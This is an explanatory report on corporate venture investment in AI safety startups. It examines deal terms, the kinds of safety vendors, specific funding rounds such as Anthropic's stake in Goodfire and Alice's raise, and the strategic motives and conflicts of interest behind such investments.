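# Corporate venture investment in AI safety startups: patterns, motives and conflicts of interest

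## Corporate venture capital and the companies that sell AI safety

In corporate venture capital, an operating company buys a minority stake in a startup, either directly or through an investment arm it owns, such as Intel Capital or Google's GV. Some of this money now goes to AI safety startups, which test AI systems, study their inner workings, monitor them in use, certify them, or insure against the harm they cause. Investors in these startups include developers (companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), other large technology firms, and individuals who own shares in developers.

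Stakes of this kind are common in the technology industry. They deserve closer attention here because some of these startups evaluate AI systems, and governments, customers and the public may rely on their findings. An investor may own part of a company whose findings affect the investor's main business. How much that matters depends on what the investor bought and what the startup sells.

### Shares, grants, contracts and purchases

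A study from Cass Business School, *How do corporate venture capitalists do deals*, defines corporate venture capital as "minority equity investments by established corporations in privately held entrepreneurial ventures". The definition excludes a corporation that invests in a fund that someone else manages, even if it is the fund's only backer, because the corporation does not pick the startups.

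An ordinary venture fund invests money that pension funds, endowments and similar institutions commit for a limited term, and the partners who run the fund typically keep a fifth of the profits, according to the yearbook of the NVCA (2026), the trade association of American venture investors. The partners need the startup's shares to rise in value, and then they need a buyer for them. A corporation invests its own money and also has a business to run. It is a strategic investor if it wants the investment to benefit that business as well as earn a return. According to NIST, the American standards agency, the startup usually gets cash and in-kind help, and the corporation gets an early view of new technology and possible partners.

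An angel investor is an individual who buys startup shares with personal money. When a senior employee of an AI developer does this, the developer gets no stake in the startup, though the employee's wealth may consist largely of the developer's stock.

Buying shares is only one way a developer can support a small firm that tests models. A grant gives the developer no claim on the firm's future value, although a firm that hopes for a second grant has a reason to stay on good terms with the funder. Under a customer contract, the developer pays for work and can decline to renew. Permission to examine a model also creates a tie, even when no money changes hands, because the firm needs access to do its tests and the developer can withdraw it. Acquisition creates the strongest tie because the developer takes control and the firm is, in practice, no longer independent.

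If the developer does buy shares, the size of its stake depends on the startup's valuation. In NVCA's worked example, an investor puts $10 million into a startup that both sides value at $40 million before the deal. The post-money valuation, which includes the new cash, is $50 million, so the investor owns 20 percent. Investors usually hold preferred stock, which carries protections that the common stock of founders and employees lacks, but the post-money valuation prices every share as if it were preferred. The finance researchers Gornall and Strebulaev, whose work the yearbook cites, found that post-money valuations overstate fair value by about 50 percent for this reason.

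Twenty percent is a minority stake, but a minority investor can still have control. Under NVCA's glossary definition, an investor has control if it owns more than half the shares or the largest block, and special voting rights can also confer control. Readers therefore can't tell much about control from a percentage in a press release without seeing the contract.

### What comes with the shares

Startups seldom publish their investment contracts. The fullest public account of such terms in AI is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator. FTC staff used legal powers to obtain internal documents about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. These deals show what a corporate investor can ask for, but all three were with AI developers and ran to billions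 of dollars, so safety startups may have signed different terms.

Preferred stock mostly protects investors' money. If the company is sold or wound up, preferred shareholders get their investment back before common shareholders receive anything. Investors get influence over the company through other terms of the deal.

A board seat is normally the strongest of these. Directors oversee strategy, approve budgets and fundraising, and decide on major changes to the company. An investor's nominee takes part in these decisions but can be outvoted, and like every director owes a duty to the company, not to the investor who proposed them. Vetoes give narrower influence. According to NVCA, preferred shareholders typically receive them over new fundraising, acquisitions and changes to the company's charter. Shareholders often exercise them as a group, so a small holder may need the support of others.

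Influence varies among the investors in a round. The lead investor negotiates the price and takes a board seat, while the others usually join on the same financial terms but have a smaller role. A corporation that joins a round led by a venture fund may own shares but have little say, and may not even have a vote. FTC staff cite press reports that Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic.

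A board observer can attend meetings, read the board papers and speak, but cannot vote. Microsoft held an observer seat at OpenAI and gave it up in 2024. A spokesperson said Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI and attend regular stakeholder meetings.

Even without a board seat, an investor can hold information rights, which entitle it to accounts, forecasts or notice of important decisions. Venture investors often ask for broader "management rights", which NVCA's glossary describes as rights to consult with managers on key operational issues, attend board meetings and review the finances. Consultation rights go further than information rights because managers must listen to the investor, though they need not agree. FTC staff found consultation rights in at least one of the three partnerships and advance notice of important decisions in at least one. They also noted that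 investors had used such rights to very different degrees.

Information alone can be valuable to an investor. At least one cloud company could see its partner's customer counts, and one followed its partner's weekly revenue. The equivalent for a safety startup would be a list of the AI companies that have hired it and what they hired it to do. Confidentiality clauses in the startup's customer contracts determine whether an investor also sees the test results.

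A pre-emptive right lets an investor buy shares in later rounds to keep its percentage of the company. This preserves the influence its stake already carries but doesn't add to it. If a startup raises $40 million at a post-money valuation of $200 million, the new shares make up a fifth of the company, and an investor that held 20 percent falls to 16 percent. With a pre-emptive right, the investor may buy a fifth of the new shares for $8 million and return to 20 percent.

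"Right of first refusal" can mean different things. In NVCA's glossary, it is the startup's right to buy shares that employees want to sell before those shares are offered to outsiders. An investor can negotiate a stronger version that covers a sale of the whole company, letting it match another firm's offer and buy the startup. This gives the investor influence over who ends up owning the startup, because other bidders may be unwilling to spend months on an offer that the investor can match. Mergers and acquisitions are also the main way venture investors turn their shares into money, accounting for 1,396 of 1,463 American exits in 2025.

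The last item often comes from a commercial agreement that the investor and startup sign alongside the share purchase, rather than from a shareholder right. In the partnerships that FTC staff examined, the developers promised to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Google had put $2.55 billion into Anthropic, by public accounts, and Anthropic had committed at least $3 billion to Google's cloud. One of the cloud companies claimed publicly that separate teams had handled the investment and the cloud contract, but internal documents from several of the companies suggested that they saw the two as linked. For a safety startup, the agreement might provide a testing contract, cheap computing or early access to a model. Such an agreement can give an investor more leverage than its votes do, because a startup that draws half its revenue from one shareholder has to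 consider that shareholder's wishes regardless of who sits on the board.

### What safety vendors sell

A safety vendor is a company that sells products or services meant to make AI systems safer or to show how safe they are. Its customers are developers and deployers. Deployers are organisations that use other companies' models in their own products or work, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot or a hospital that uses AI to summarise patient notes.

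| Product | What the buyer gets | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Tests of what a model can do, and deliberate attempts to make it misbehave | Developers; some deployers and governments |
| Interpretability | Methods for working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer | Developers, and others who hold a model's weights |
| Runtime monitoring | Filters and alarms that check a live system's inputs, outputs and actions | Mostly deployers |
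| Governance software | Records of which AI systems an organisation uses, their risks and the rules that apply | Mostly deployers |
| Certification | A finding that a system or an organisation meets a stated standard | The company under assessment |
| Insurance | Payment if an AI system causes a loss that the policy covers | Deployers, and companies that sell AI products |

Much of the right-hand column follows from what access the vendor needs. Most interpretability methods need a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers of closed models don't release their weights, so an interpretability company must either win developers as customers or work on models whose weights are public. A monitoring product can sit between a model and its users without access to the weights, and any deployer can install one. An outsider can run many dangerous-capability tests through the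 same interface that customers use, but needs the developer's cooperation to examine a model before release or with its safeguards switched off.

For questions of independence, it is more useful to divide vendors into those that sell a tool and those that sell a judgement. A deployer that uses a monitoring filter suffers if the filter misses attacks, so it has good reason to test the product and change supplier if necessary. A company that pays for a certificate mainly wants to show it to others, so a lenient certifier may suit it very well. The people who rely on the certificate had no part in choosing the certifier and usually cannot repeat its work, so they need a reason to trust it. An ownership tie between the certifier and the company it assesses weakens that reason. Here, "assessor" means a vendor or nonprofit whose findings outsiders are meant to rely on.

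The same firm can be both a tool supplier and an assessor. A red-teaming company that reports flaws privately, so the developer can fix them before release, provides something close to a tool. If the developer then publishes the results as evidence that the model is safe, the company has become an assessor, perhaps without changing its methods. Others may also read an insurance policy as a sign that a system is acceptable, but an insurer pays if it misjudges the risk, while a certifier often does not. Tools have problems too, because rare failures are hard for a buyer to detect, and a deployer may run a weak filter for a long time without knowing it.

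*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction between audit and assurance from accounting. An audit, in the paper's sense, mainly examines a system's results, usually after deployment, to find where it falls short of the rules. Assurance also covers the process by which people built the system, continues throughout the system's life and aims at improvement. The paper argues for outside assessors to limit conflicts of interest, and Kim and colleagues tried their procedure on a document-tagging tool at a private company and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency. However, they define a third party only as people external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. The definition does not mention ownership, so a testing firm in which the developer owned 20 percent could satisfy it.

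### How common corporate investors are

Corporate investment is so common among AI startups that finding it in any one company proves little. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that 71 percent of top US AI startups had at least one corporate investor. Corporations made up 16 percent of all investors in those startups, and they backed top AI startups more often than leading startups in other industries. Among the corporate investors CSET classed as strategic, GV (formerly Google Ventures) was the most active, ahead of Intel. The bank Wells Fargo was the most active of those it classed as financial.

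The figure predates the current AI boom. It very probably comes from the same data as *From China to San Francisco* (Kagan, Gelles and Arnold, 2021), a companion brief that describes its method in the same words. That brief covers 177 companies from lists of promising AI startups that Forbes and the research firm CB Insights published in 2019 and 2020. Its investment records, taken from the database Crunchbase on 16 September 2020, go back to 1998, but most of the investments date from 2017 or later. The brief's counts exclude grants and loans.

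The 71 percent figure is also high in large part because successful startups have many investors. The companion brief lists 1,191 investors across its 177 companies, or nearly seven per company. If seven investors were drawn at random from a pool that was 16 percent corporate, at least one would be a corporation about 70 percent of the time. The figure is therefore compatible with corporations holding small stakes in rounds with many investors, and it does not measure their influence.

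NVCA reports that deals with a corporate investor came to $184.6 billion in 2025, or 57.7 percent of American venture investment by value, the first time the share had passed half. For AI alone, PitchBook's *Meta’s $10B bet on Scale AI highlights a trend* put the share at nearly 75 percent. GoingVC's *Corporate Venture Capital and the Concentration of AI Capital* cites industry data for the first half of 2026 showing that corporate investors took part in 82.6 percent of all American venture investment by value but only 21.1 percent of deals, their lowest share of deals in a decade. A few very large rounds account for the gap between the two shares, and the dollar totals include the whole round even if the corporation supplied a small part of it.

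None of these figures covers safety vendors separately, and most of those vendors are younger and smaller than the companies on CSET's lists. By the same rough arithmetic, a startup with three investors has about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them is a corporation.

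## Who has invested in AI safety companies

In April 2025 Anthropic bought shares in Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models. This is the clearest case of an AI developer taking a direct stake in an AI safety company. Most of the other corporations with confirmed stakes in such companies make chips, phones, business software or security products. Where the lead investor is known, it was always a venture or growth fund. The number of shares each corporation got is almost never public.

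The field is small. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026), from a firm that sells market research, counts 54 funding rounds by specialist AI safety companies between January 2024 and May 2026, totaling about $1.43 billion. The count leaves out rounds below $300,000, rounds of undisclosed size, and companies for which AI safety is a sideline. The worldwide total for 2025 was $626 million, equivalent to about 0.2 percent of the roughly $320 billion that NVCA reports American startups of all kinds raised that year.

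New Market Pitch lists nine companies that raised about $439 million in the first five months of 2026. Three of them (LMArena, Goodfire and WitnessAI) raised 81.5 percent of the total. Evaluation companies raised about $153 million, Goodfire raised $150 million for interpretability, monitoring companies raised $88 million, sellers of governance software raised $41 million, and the one red-teaming company raised $7 million. New Market Pitch has no category for certification or insurance, so its figures show little about vendors whose business depends on outsiders trusting their judgement.

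Startups usually raise money in rounds, starting with a seed round and continuing to Series A, B and C as they grow. The table lists thirteen rounds between August 2024 and November 2026. *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable* (Dina, 2026) is the source for the most recent one. The Goodfire and Alice rounds come from company announcements and press reports, and the other eight come from New Market Pitch. A dash means no name is confirmed, so an investor of that kind may still have taken part.

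| Vendor | What it sells | Date | Round | Lead investor and known rights | Corporate investor and known rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Interpretability | Aug 2024 | $7M seed | Lightspeed | Anthology Fund (Menlo with Anthropic); no rights known |
| Goodfire | Interpretability | Apr 2025 | $50M Series A | Menlo; board seat | Anthropic, reportedly $1M; no rights known |
| Goodfire | Interpretability | Feb 2026 | $150M Series B | B Capital | Salesforce Ventures; no rights known |
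| LMArena | Evaluation | Jan–May 2026 | $150M Series A | — | — |
| WitnessAI | Monitoring | Jan–May 2026 | $58M growth round | — | — |
| JetStream Security | Governance software | Jan–May 2026 | $34M first round | — | — |
| Fiddler AI | Monitoring and governance | Jan–May 2026 | $30M Series C | — | Mozilla Ventures; no rights known |
| AIM Intelligence | Red-teaming | Jan–May 2026 | $7M later round | — | — |
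| OpenBox AI | Governance software | Jan–May 2026 | $5M first round | — | — |
| Galtea | Evaluation | Jan–May 2026 | $3.2M later round | — | Mozilla Ventures; no rights known |
| Skipr | Governance software | Jan–May 2026 | $2M first round | — | — |
| Alice | Red-teaming and monitoring | Aug 2026 | $140M | Apax Digital; board seat | Phoenix Financial; Samsung Electronics and SentinelOne, by press reports; no rights known |
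| Dante Security | Monitoring of AI agents | Nov 2026 | $10M seed | NFX | — |

Three of the nine rounds from early 2026 have a confirmed corporate investor. Salesforce Ventures joined Goodfire's round, and Mozilla Ventures, owned by the maker of the Firefox browser, backed Fiddler AI and Galtea. New Market Pitch also lists the investment arms of Qualcomm, Samsung and the security company CrowdStrike among the backers of the nine companies, but does not specify which rounds they joined. If each joined a different one of the remaining six rounds, corporations took part in six of the nine. The number could be higher, because New Market Pitch named only sixteen of the roughly 45 investors it counted.

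Chance would produce a similar result. The nine rounds had 45 investors, an average of five each. If 16 percent of investors are corporations, as in CSET's data, about 58 percent of five-investor rounds, or roughly five in nine, would include at least one corporation. The sample is tiny, but it gives no sign that corporations favor or avoid safety companies compared with other AI startups.

### Three ways in

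A developer can buy shares directly, as Anthropic did. It is then a party to the investment contract, and its name appears on the startup's shareholder register.

A developer can also reach startups through a fund that it runs with a venture firm. Anthropic launched the Anthology Fund with Menlo Ventures, and AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* puts the fund's size at $100 million. Such a fund lets the developer meet promising startups early and gives the startups a connection to the developer before it has bought any of their shares.

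If Anthropic put capital into the fund, it has an indirect interest in every startup the fund backs. If it only helps to find and support the startups, it has a relationship with them but no shares. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) describes the fund as one that Menlo and Anthropic lead together, but does not specify how they divided the cost.

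The Anthology Fund is also hard to classify as corporate venture capital, because the usual definition excludes funds that the company doesn't manage itself. As a co-leader, Anthropic may well help choose the startups. If it does, it has one of the main powers of a corporate investor, even if all the money came from Menlo.

The third way to invest is through an investment arm such as Salesforce Ventures. The parent company supplies the money and employs specialist staff to pick startups. The arm may have its own name, offices and targets for returns, but the parent owns the shares. One arm can hold stakes in many companies, including companies that do business with each other. Salesforce Ventures has backed Goodfire, and Caproasia's *United States AI Research Startup Anthropic 7 Co-Founders Fortune Increased* lists it among Anthropic's investors.

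Press reports sometimes fail to distinguish a parent company from its venture arm. New Market Pitch lists Samsung Ventures as a backer of at least one of the nine companies it counted in early 2026, while the reports on Alice name Samsung Electronics. The distinction matters little for ownership but more for information, because an investment team that keeps a startup's documents to itself poses less of a problem than one that shares them with product managers.

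### Goodfire's three rounds

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024. McGrath had previously helped start the interpretability team at DeepMind. The company sells tools for finding and changing the internal features of a model that produce a given behaviour.

*Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced Goodfire's first round on 15 August 2024. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, and Menlo was among the other investors. The announcement did not mention Anthropic, but Menlo later wrote that its money had come from the Anthology Fund, which is connected to Anthropic, and that Goodfire was one of the fund's first investments.

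Menlo Ventures led Goodfire's $50 million Series A in April 2025, and Menlo partner Deedy Das joined Goodfire's board. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the other investors, along with Lightspeed, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing and South Park Commons. It does not give a valuation or the amount any individual investor contributed.

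The $1 million usually quoted for Anthropic's share comes from the trade press. AIM Research reported it and wrote that the money went through the Anthology Fund. But Menlo, which led the round and helps run the fund, described the investment as Anthropic's first direct one in another company. Menlo was in a better position to know, and Goodfire's announcement supports Menlo's account by listing the two investors separately.

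PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*, relaying another outlet's report, also described Anthropic's investment in Goodfire as its first in another startup. The Anthology Fund had already backed Goodfire by then, so people close to the deal apparently did not count the fund's investments as Anthropic's own. However, they might still have called this Anthropic's first investment if Anthropic had supplied a small part of the fund's money.

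Anthropic invested $1 million, or 2 percent of the $50 million round, which Menlo led. Lead investors usually contribute 30 to 80 percent of a round, according to an industry guide cited by Fan and Nguyen (2025) in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. On that basis, Menlo invested $15 million to $40 million, or fifteen to forty times as much as Anthropic. Anthropic featured prominently in the publicity, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supplied a quotation for the announcement, but Menlo received the board seat and far more of the shares.

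Goodfire announced a $150 million Series B at a valuation of $1.25 billion in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. B Capital, which had joined the Series A, led the round. The other investors named were Juniper Ventures, DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures, Menlo, Lightspeed, South Park Commons, Wing and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Anthropic is not named, though the list ends with "and others". Goodfire's three rounds raised about $207 million in total.

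### What Anthropic's stake is worth

The value of the stake depends first on what Goodfire was worth in April 2025. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, gives a valuation of $200 million but does not specify whether that includes the money raised in the round. If it does, $1 million bought 0.5 percent of Goodfire. If it doesn't, the company was worth $250 million after the deal and the stake was 0.4 percent. The size of the round doesn't show which is right, because Goodfire would have sold 25 percent of itself in the first case and 20 percent in the second, and both are ordinary for a Series A.

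Goodfire sold $150 million of new shares in its Series B. If the $1.25 billion valuation was post-money, those shares made up 12 percent of the company, and the stake of any shareholder who bought none of them shrank by the same proportion. Anthropic's stake would have fallen from 0.5 percent to 0.44 percent.

| If the $200M valuation was | Stake after Series A | Stake after Series B | Value at $1.25B | Value at $5B |
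|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-money | 0.50% | 0.44% | $5.5M | $22M |
| Pre-money | 0.40% | 0.35% | $4.4M | $17.6M |

The last column uses the price OpenAI considered paying for Goodfire in 2026, which was $5 billion or more according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. No sale at that price has taken place, so $22 million is what Anthropic's stake might have fetched, not a gain it has made.

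The calculation assumes that Anthropic invested $1 million, bought on the same terms as the rest of the round, and has not bought or sold shares since. It also ignores any shares that Goodfire set aside for employees. If Goodfire had created a new employee pool equal to 5 percent of the company at the time of the Series B, Anthropic's 0.5 percent stake would have fallen to about 0.42 percent, worth $5.2 million. With a pre-emptive right, Anthropic could have bought 0.5 percent of the new shares for $750,000 and kept its stake at 0.5 percent.

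The $5.5 million figure is probably more than a buyer would pay for the stake today, because post-money valuations tend to overstate fair value. Gornall and Strebulaev found an average overstatement of 50 percent, which would put the stake nearer $3.7 million. The problem would largely disappear in a sale at $5 billion. Investors have put in only about $207 million, so under standard terms preferred shareholders would gain by converting to common stock and taking an equal price per share.

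Under any of these assumptions, the stake is too small to give Anthropic control of Goodfire through votes. It is also trivial for Anthropic, which raised $30 billion in its Series G at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. Even $22 million is less than 0.01 percent of that valuation. Any influence the investment gives Anthropic over Goodfire, or any reason it gives Goodfire to please Anthropic, must come mainly from something other than the number of shares, such as information rights, a commercial relationship or the value of Anthropic's name to a young company.

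### Alice, a large vendor without a known developer owner

Anthropic and Google also use Alice, an Israeli safety company in which neither is known to hold shares. Alice, formerly called ActiveFence, spent eight years cataloguing harmful material on the internet before it began testing AI. Its staff attack models before release with malicious prompts and simulated tasks, and it sells companies tools for checking AI systems already in use. Its other customers include the AI developer Cohere.

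Alice announced a $140 million round on 25 August 2026, which doubled its total funding to $280 million. Apax Digital, a fund that invests in established technology companies, led the round and takes a board seat. Alice named MoreTech and Phoenix Financial, an Israeli insurance and investment group, as new investors. Several existing backers also took part, including NFX, which later led Dante Security's seed round.

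Dina (2026), in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*, noted that Bloomberg and the Israeli press had reported two more investors, Samsung Electronics and the publicly traded security company SentinelOne. Alice's release named neither. If the reports are right, Alice has corporate shareholders, but no AI developer of the kind that hires it to test frontier models is known to be among them.

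The valuation is also uncertain. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told Bloomberg that the round valued the company at close to $1 billion, while the Israeli papers Calcalist and Globes reported $700 million to $800 million and $800 million, respectively. If all of these are post-money figures, the investors in the round bought between 14 and 20 percent of Alice for their $140 million. If Apax took the usual 30 to 80 percent of the round, it bought between 4 and 16 percent of the company, and the other investors together bought at most 14 percent. That remainder includes Samsung's and SentinelOne's new shares, but no public information gives a narrower range for them.

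Alice is evidence that a company can grow large by testing developers' models without selling shares to those developers. It still depends on them for some of its revenue and for permission to test models before release.

### Who leads and who joins

The lead investor is confirmed for five of the thirteen rounds, and in all five it was a fund whose main business is investing. The two board seats on record, at Goodfire and Alice, also went to such funds. Corporations joined on terms that someone else had negotiated, as they often do elsewhere in venture capital. This makes them less likely to own a large share of any of these companies, though a lead investor that took only 30 percent of a round would leave 70 percent for others.

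Most of the corporate investors use AI or sell products around it. Salesforce sells business software with AI built in. CrowdStrike and SentinelOne sell security products to the same kinds of company that buy AI monitoring, and Qualcomm and Samsung make chips and devices that run AI models. These investors have commercial reasons to care whether a vendor succeeds, but Anthropic is the only confirmed investor in these thirteen rounds whose frontier models a vendor might have to criticise.

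Corporate investors have backed Goodfire in interpretability, Fiddler AI in monitoring, Galtea in evaluation and Alice in red-teaming, in rounds that ranged from $3.2 million to $150 million. The table shows no confirmed corporate investor in governance software, but the investment arms on New Market Pitch's list that have not been matched to a company could easily have backed a governance software vendor.

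Counting only corporate investors also leaves out common owners, which are funds that hold shares in both a developer and a company that assesses or serves it. Lightspeed led Goodfire's seed round and Menlo led its Series A, and Anthropic lists both among the investors in its Series G. Their stakes in Goodfire are very probably much larger than Anthropic's. Anthropic's list also includes Insight Partners, which New Market Pitch names as a backer of at least one of the nine companies that raised money in early 2026.

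### What the public record leaves out

Funding announcements are publicity, and companies choose which investors to name. Goodfire's three announcements end their lists of investors with "several notable angels", "other notable investors" and "others". Alice did not name two corporate investors that journalists later identified. Absence from an announcement is therefore weak evidence that a company did not invest, and some investments may appear only in press reports.

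The sizes of individual stakes are harder still to find. Anthropic's reported $1 million investment is the only amount known for any corporate investor in the table. An American startup that raises money privately normally files a short notice with the securities regulator, called Form D, which gives the amount raised and the names of directors and executives, but not who bought how many shares. If a round's valuation isn't published, outsiders can't work out even the combined percentage that the new investors bought.

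Investors' rights are equally obscure, and the same announcement can cover very different arrangements. Voting rights, for example, can depend on the type of share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 before its planned stock market listing, the holders of its non-voting Class N shares are mainly strategic business partners. Those shares generally gain a vote only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Goodfire has published nothing comparable about the shares Anthropic holds in it.

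A stock market listing will require Anthropic to disclose far more about itself, but perhaps not much about holdings like this one. Securities rules focus on information that would matter to a reasonable investor, and a company of Anthropic's size could normally include a stake of a few million dollars in a larger total without reporting it separately. A developer could therefore own part of a safety vendor even if its accounts don't mention the stake.

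Commercial agreements are the largest gap in the public record. Neither Goodfire nor Menlo mentioned a contract alongside Anthropic's purchase, so it is unclear whether there was one. Alice is open about working for Anthropic and Google, but Schwartz declined to tell Bloomberg which models it had tested, citing confidentiality. Its fees are not public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether either developer supplies 2 percent of Alice's revenue or 40 percent. That share could affect Alice's independence more than a stake the size of Anthropic's in Goodfire.

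## Why companies make these investments

Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is too small to affect its finances, so Anthropic presumably wanted something besides a return. A company might buy shares in a safety vendor to make money, learn about a technology early, secure a supply of safety tools, raise demand for its own products, gain an option to buy the vendor, get access to the vendor's staff, improve its own reputation, or reduce AI risk. One purchase can serve several of these aims. Press releases rarely reveal which aims applied, since an investor would say much the same thing in every case. The terms of the deal and the investor's later behaviour are better evidence.

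### Strategic and financial aims

Henry Chesbrough, who studies innovation, sorted corporate investments into four types in a 2002 article for Harvard Business Review. According to Global Corporate Venturing's *Balancing strategic and financial value*, his grid classifies investments by whether the corporation mainly wants to help its own business or earn a return on the shares, and by how tightly the startup's work connects with the corporation's own resources and processes. The examples in the last column are invented.

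| Type | Main aim | Link to the investor's operations | Example with a safety vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Strategic | Tight | A developer backs a red-teaming firm and runs the firm's tests before each release |
| Enabling | Strategic | Loose | A developer backs a monitoring startup because its product makes banks more willing to use AI |
| Emergent | Financial | Tight | A security company backs an AI-testing startup and lends it a sales team, in a market the company has not entered |
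| Passive | Financial | Loose | A phone maker buys shares in a certifier because it expects the price to rise |

An enabling investment is strategic even though the two companies have little contact. The investor has few chances to influence the vendor, but it may have as much at stake in the vendor's success as an investor that works with the vendor every day.

Most corporate investors want both strategic value and financial returns. *Corporate Venture Capital (CVC) Seeking Innovation and Strategic Growth* (MacMillan, Roberts and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey of 48 corporate venture units. Half required both but put strategic value first, and a fifth required both but put returns first. Another 15 percent wanted only strategic value, and 15 percent wanted only returns.

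Those are the units' own accounts, and outsiders may see the same investor differently. Google's GV said in a 2019 survey that it sought only financial returns, according to Global Corporate Venturing's *Profiles of two CVCs a decade after formation*. Yet CSET counted GV as the most active strategic investor in top American AI startups. Miller, who co-founded Intel Capital, thinks GV's approach is a mistake for a corporation. In Global Corporate Venturing's *Intel Capital cofounder*, Miller accepts that a unit will not survive if it keeps losing money, but argues that its purpose "has to be strategic".

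### Complements and substitutes

In *A theory of strategic venture investing*, Hellmann (2002) models when an entrepreneur should take a corporation's money. Investors can help a startup in ways that no contract can fully specify, such as technical advice and introductions to customers, so each investor helps as much as its own interests justify. A corporation's interests include its main business. *A Theory of Corporate Venture Investing*, a Stanford working paper, shows that an entrepreneur would always accept corporate money if contracts could cover everything. Because they can't, the corporation may give too little support or use its influence for its own ends.

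If the startup's product complements the corporation's, the startup's success raises demand for what the corporation sells. The corporation then gains from both its shares and its own sales, so it has more reason to help than an independent fund would, and the entrepreneur does better with the corporation's money. If the product is a mild substitute, the startup's sales come partly at the corporation's expense, and the entrepreneur does better with an independent fund. If the product is a strong substitute, Hellmann found that a syndicate of both kinds of investor works best.

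Gary Dushnitsky, a management researcher, studied a matched sample of 258 startups and 74 corporate investors. He found that a deal was more likely if the two companies' products were complementary and less likely if the products might compete, according to Knowledge at Wharton. But Masulis and Nahata, in *Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors*, classed 45 percent of the corporate investors in their sample as potential competitors of the startup. Both findings can be true, because competitors can be less likely to invest in any given startup and still make up a large share of investors.

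Founders seem to know the danger of taking investment from a competitor. Masulis and Nahata found that competitors got a smaller share of board seats than corporations with complementary products, even after allowing for the size of their investments, and also paid higher prices for their shares. The study covers only startups that went public, whose terms must be disclosed, so less successful startups may have got worse deals.

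A monitoring product is normally a complement to a developer's models, because a hospital that can catch a chatbot's mistakes is more likely to buy the chatbot. If the developer sells its own filter, the monitoring product becomes a substitute for that filter. An assessor is harder to classify, because its reports can help or hurt sales of the developer's model, but it sells nothing that competes with the model. A developer could therefore want an assessor to grow and still dislike some of its findings.

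An example with invented figures shows why complements can matter more than share prices. A developer with $10 billion in annual sales pays $1 million for a stake in a safety startup. If the stake rises tenfold in value, the developer makes a one-time gain of $9 million. If the startup's tool raises the developer's sales by 0.1 percent, it adds $10 million in sales every year. If half of that were profit, the developer would gain $5 million a year and pass $9 million before the end of the second year.

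This comparison overstates the strategic motive, though, because the developer would get the extra sales without owning any shares if the tool reached the market anyway. Only the difference the investment makes should count. If the $1 million raises the tool's chance of success by 2 percentage points, that difference is worth 2 percent of $25 million, or $500,000. The tenfold return is uncertain too. If it happens one time in ten and the stake is otherwise worthless, the shares on average just pay back the $1 million, and the $500,000 is the developer's entire expected profit.

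The complement argument is therefore strongest when a startup needs the investor's money to get started. It is weaker for Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, reportedly 2 percent of a round that Menlo led, because Goodfire would very probably have raised the money without Anthropic.

### Telling the motives apart

An investor that wanted only a financial return would choose startups on price and prospects, buy enough shares to justify the work, and sell to the highest bidder, even a competitor. MacMillan and colleagues note that units with a stronger financial interest may be more likely to take a voting board seat. Salesforce Ventures could fit this description, because an investment arm can earn a meaningful return across many stakes, but a single $1 million purchase by a developer fits it poorly. Low returns would not rule out a financial motive, since purely financial investors also lose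 money. However, *Dumb money or smart money*, the Strategic Management Society's summary of a meta-analysis, suggests that corporate investors give up part of their return to attract startups that promise strategic value.

The best-supported motive is gaining early knowledge of a technology. Dushnitsky and Michael Lenox used databases of hundreds of companies to compare corporations that made venture investments with those that did not, and found that corporations that invested more produced more patents. The result held when they weighted patents by how often later patents cited them. They also found that a corporation may need strong research of its own to learn from startups, and that much of the money went to industries where patents protect inventions poorly. Startups in such industries keep their work secret, Dushnitsky told Knowledge at Wharton, and investing is often the only way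 to see it. In a separate paper, Dushnitsky and Lenox found that corporate venture investment added most to a company's value when the company wanted to learn about new technology rather than just earn a financial return.

The correlation with patents doesn't prove that the corporations learned anything from the startups, because inventive companies may invest more. In *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital*, Ma examined 381 units that American public companies started between 1980 and 2006. Companies tended to start them when their own research was faltering. A fall of one standard deviation in a company's patent applications made it about 26 percent more likely than usual to start a unit that year, and a fall of one standard deviation in the quality of its patents, measured by citations, made it 34 percent more likely. Companies tended to close the units once their research recovered,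 and the median unit lasted about four years. Some of the later growth in patents might therefore be a recovery that would have happened anyway.

Ma's citation data are stronger evidence that companies invest to learn from startups. Corporations became more likely to cite a startup's patents only after investing in it. Ma found no such change in how likely similar companies in the investor's industry were to cite the same startups' patents.

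Anthropic has interpretability researchers who could use what Goodfire learns, as Dushnitsky and Lenox's work would predict. The investment fits Ma's pattern less well, because AI developers in 2025 were not short of new ideas. Evidence that Anthropic invested to learn from Goodfire would include information rights, an observer seat, regular meetings between the two research teams, or later Anthropic work that built on unpublished Goodfire results. Three-quarters of the units that MacMillan and colleagues surveyed always or frequently took observer seats, and more than four-fifths rated a window on new technology as very or extremely important. But anyone can read Goodfire's published research without buying shares. An investor's staff may also ignore the startup. Global Corporate Venturing describes this as common, because staff are busy and their pay depends on other work.

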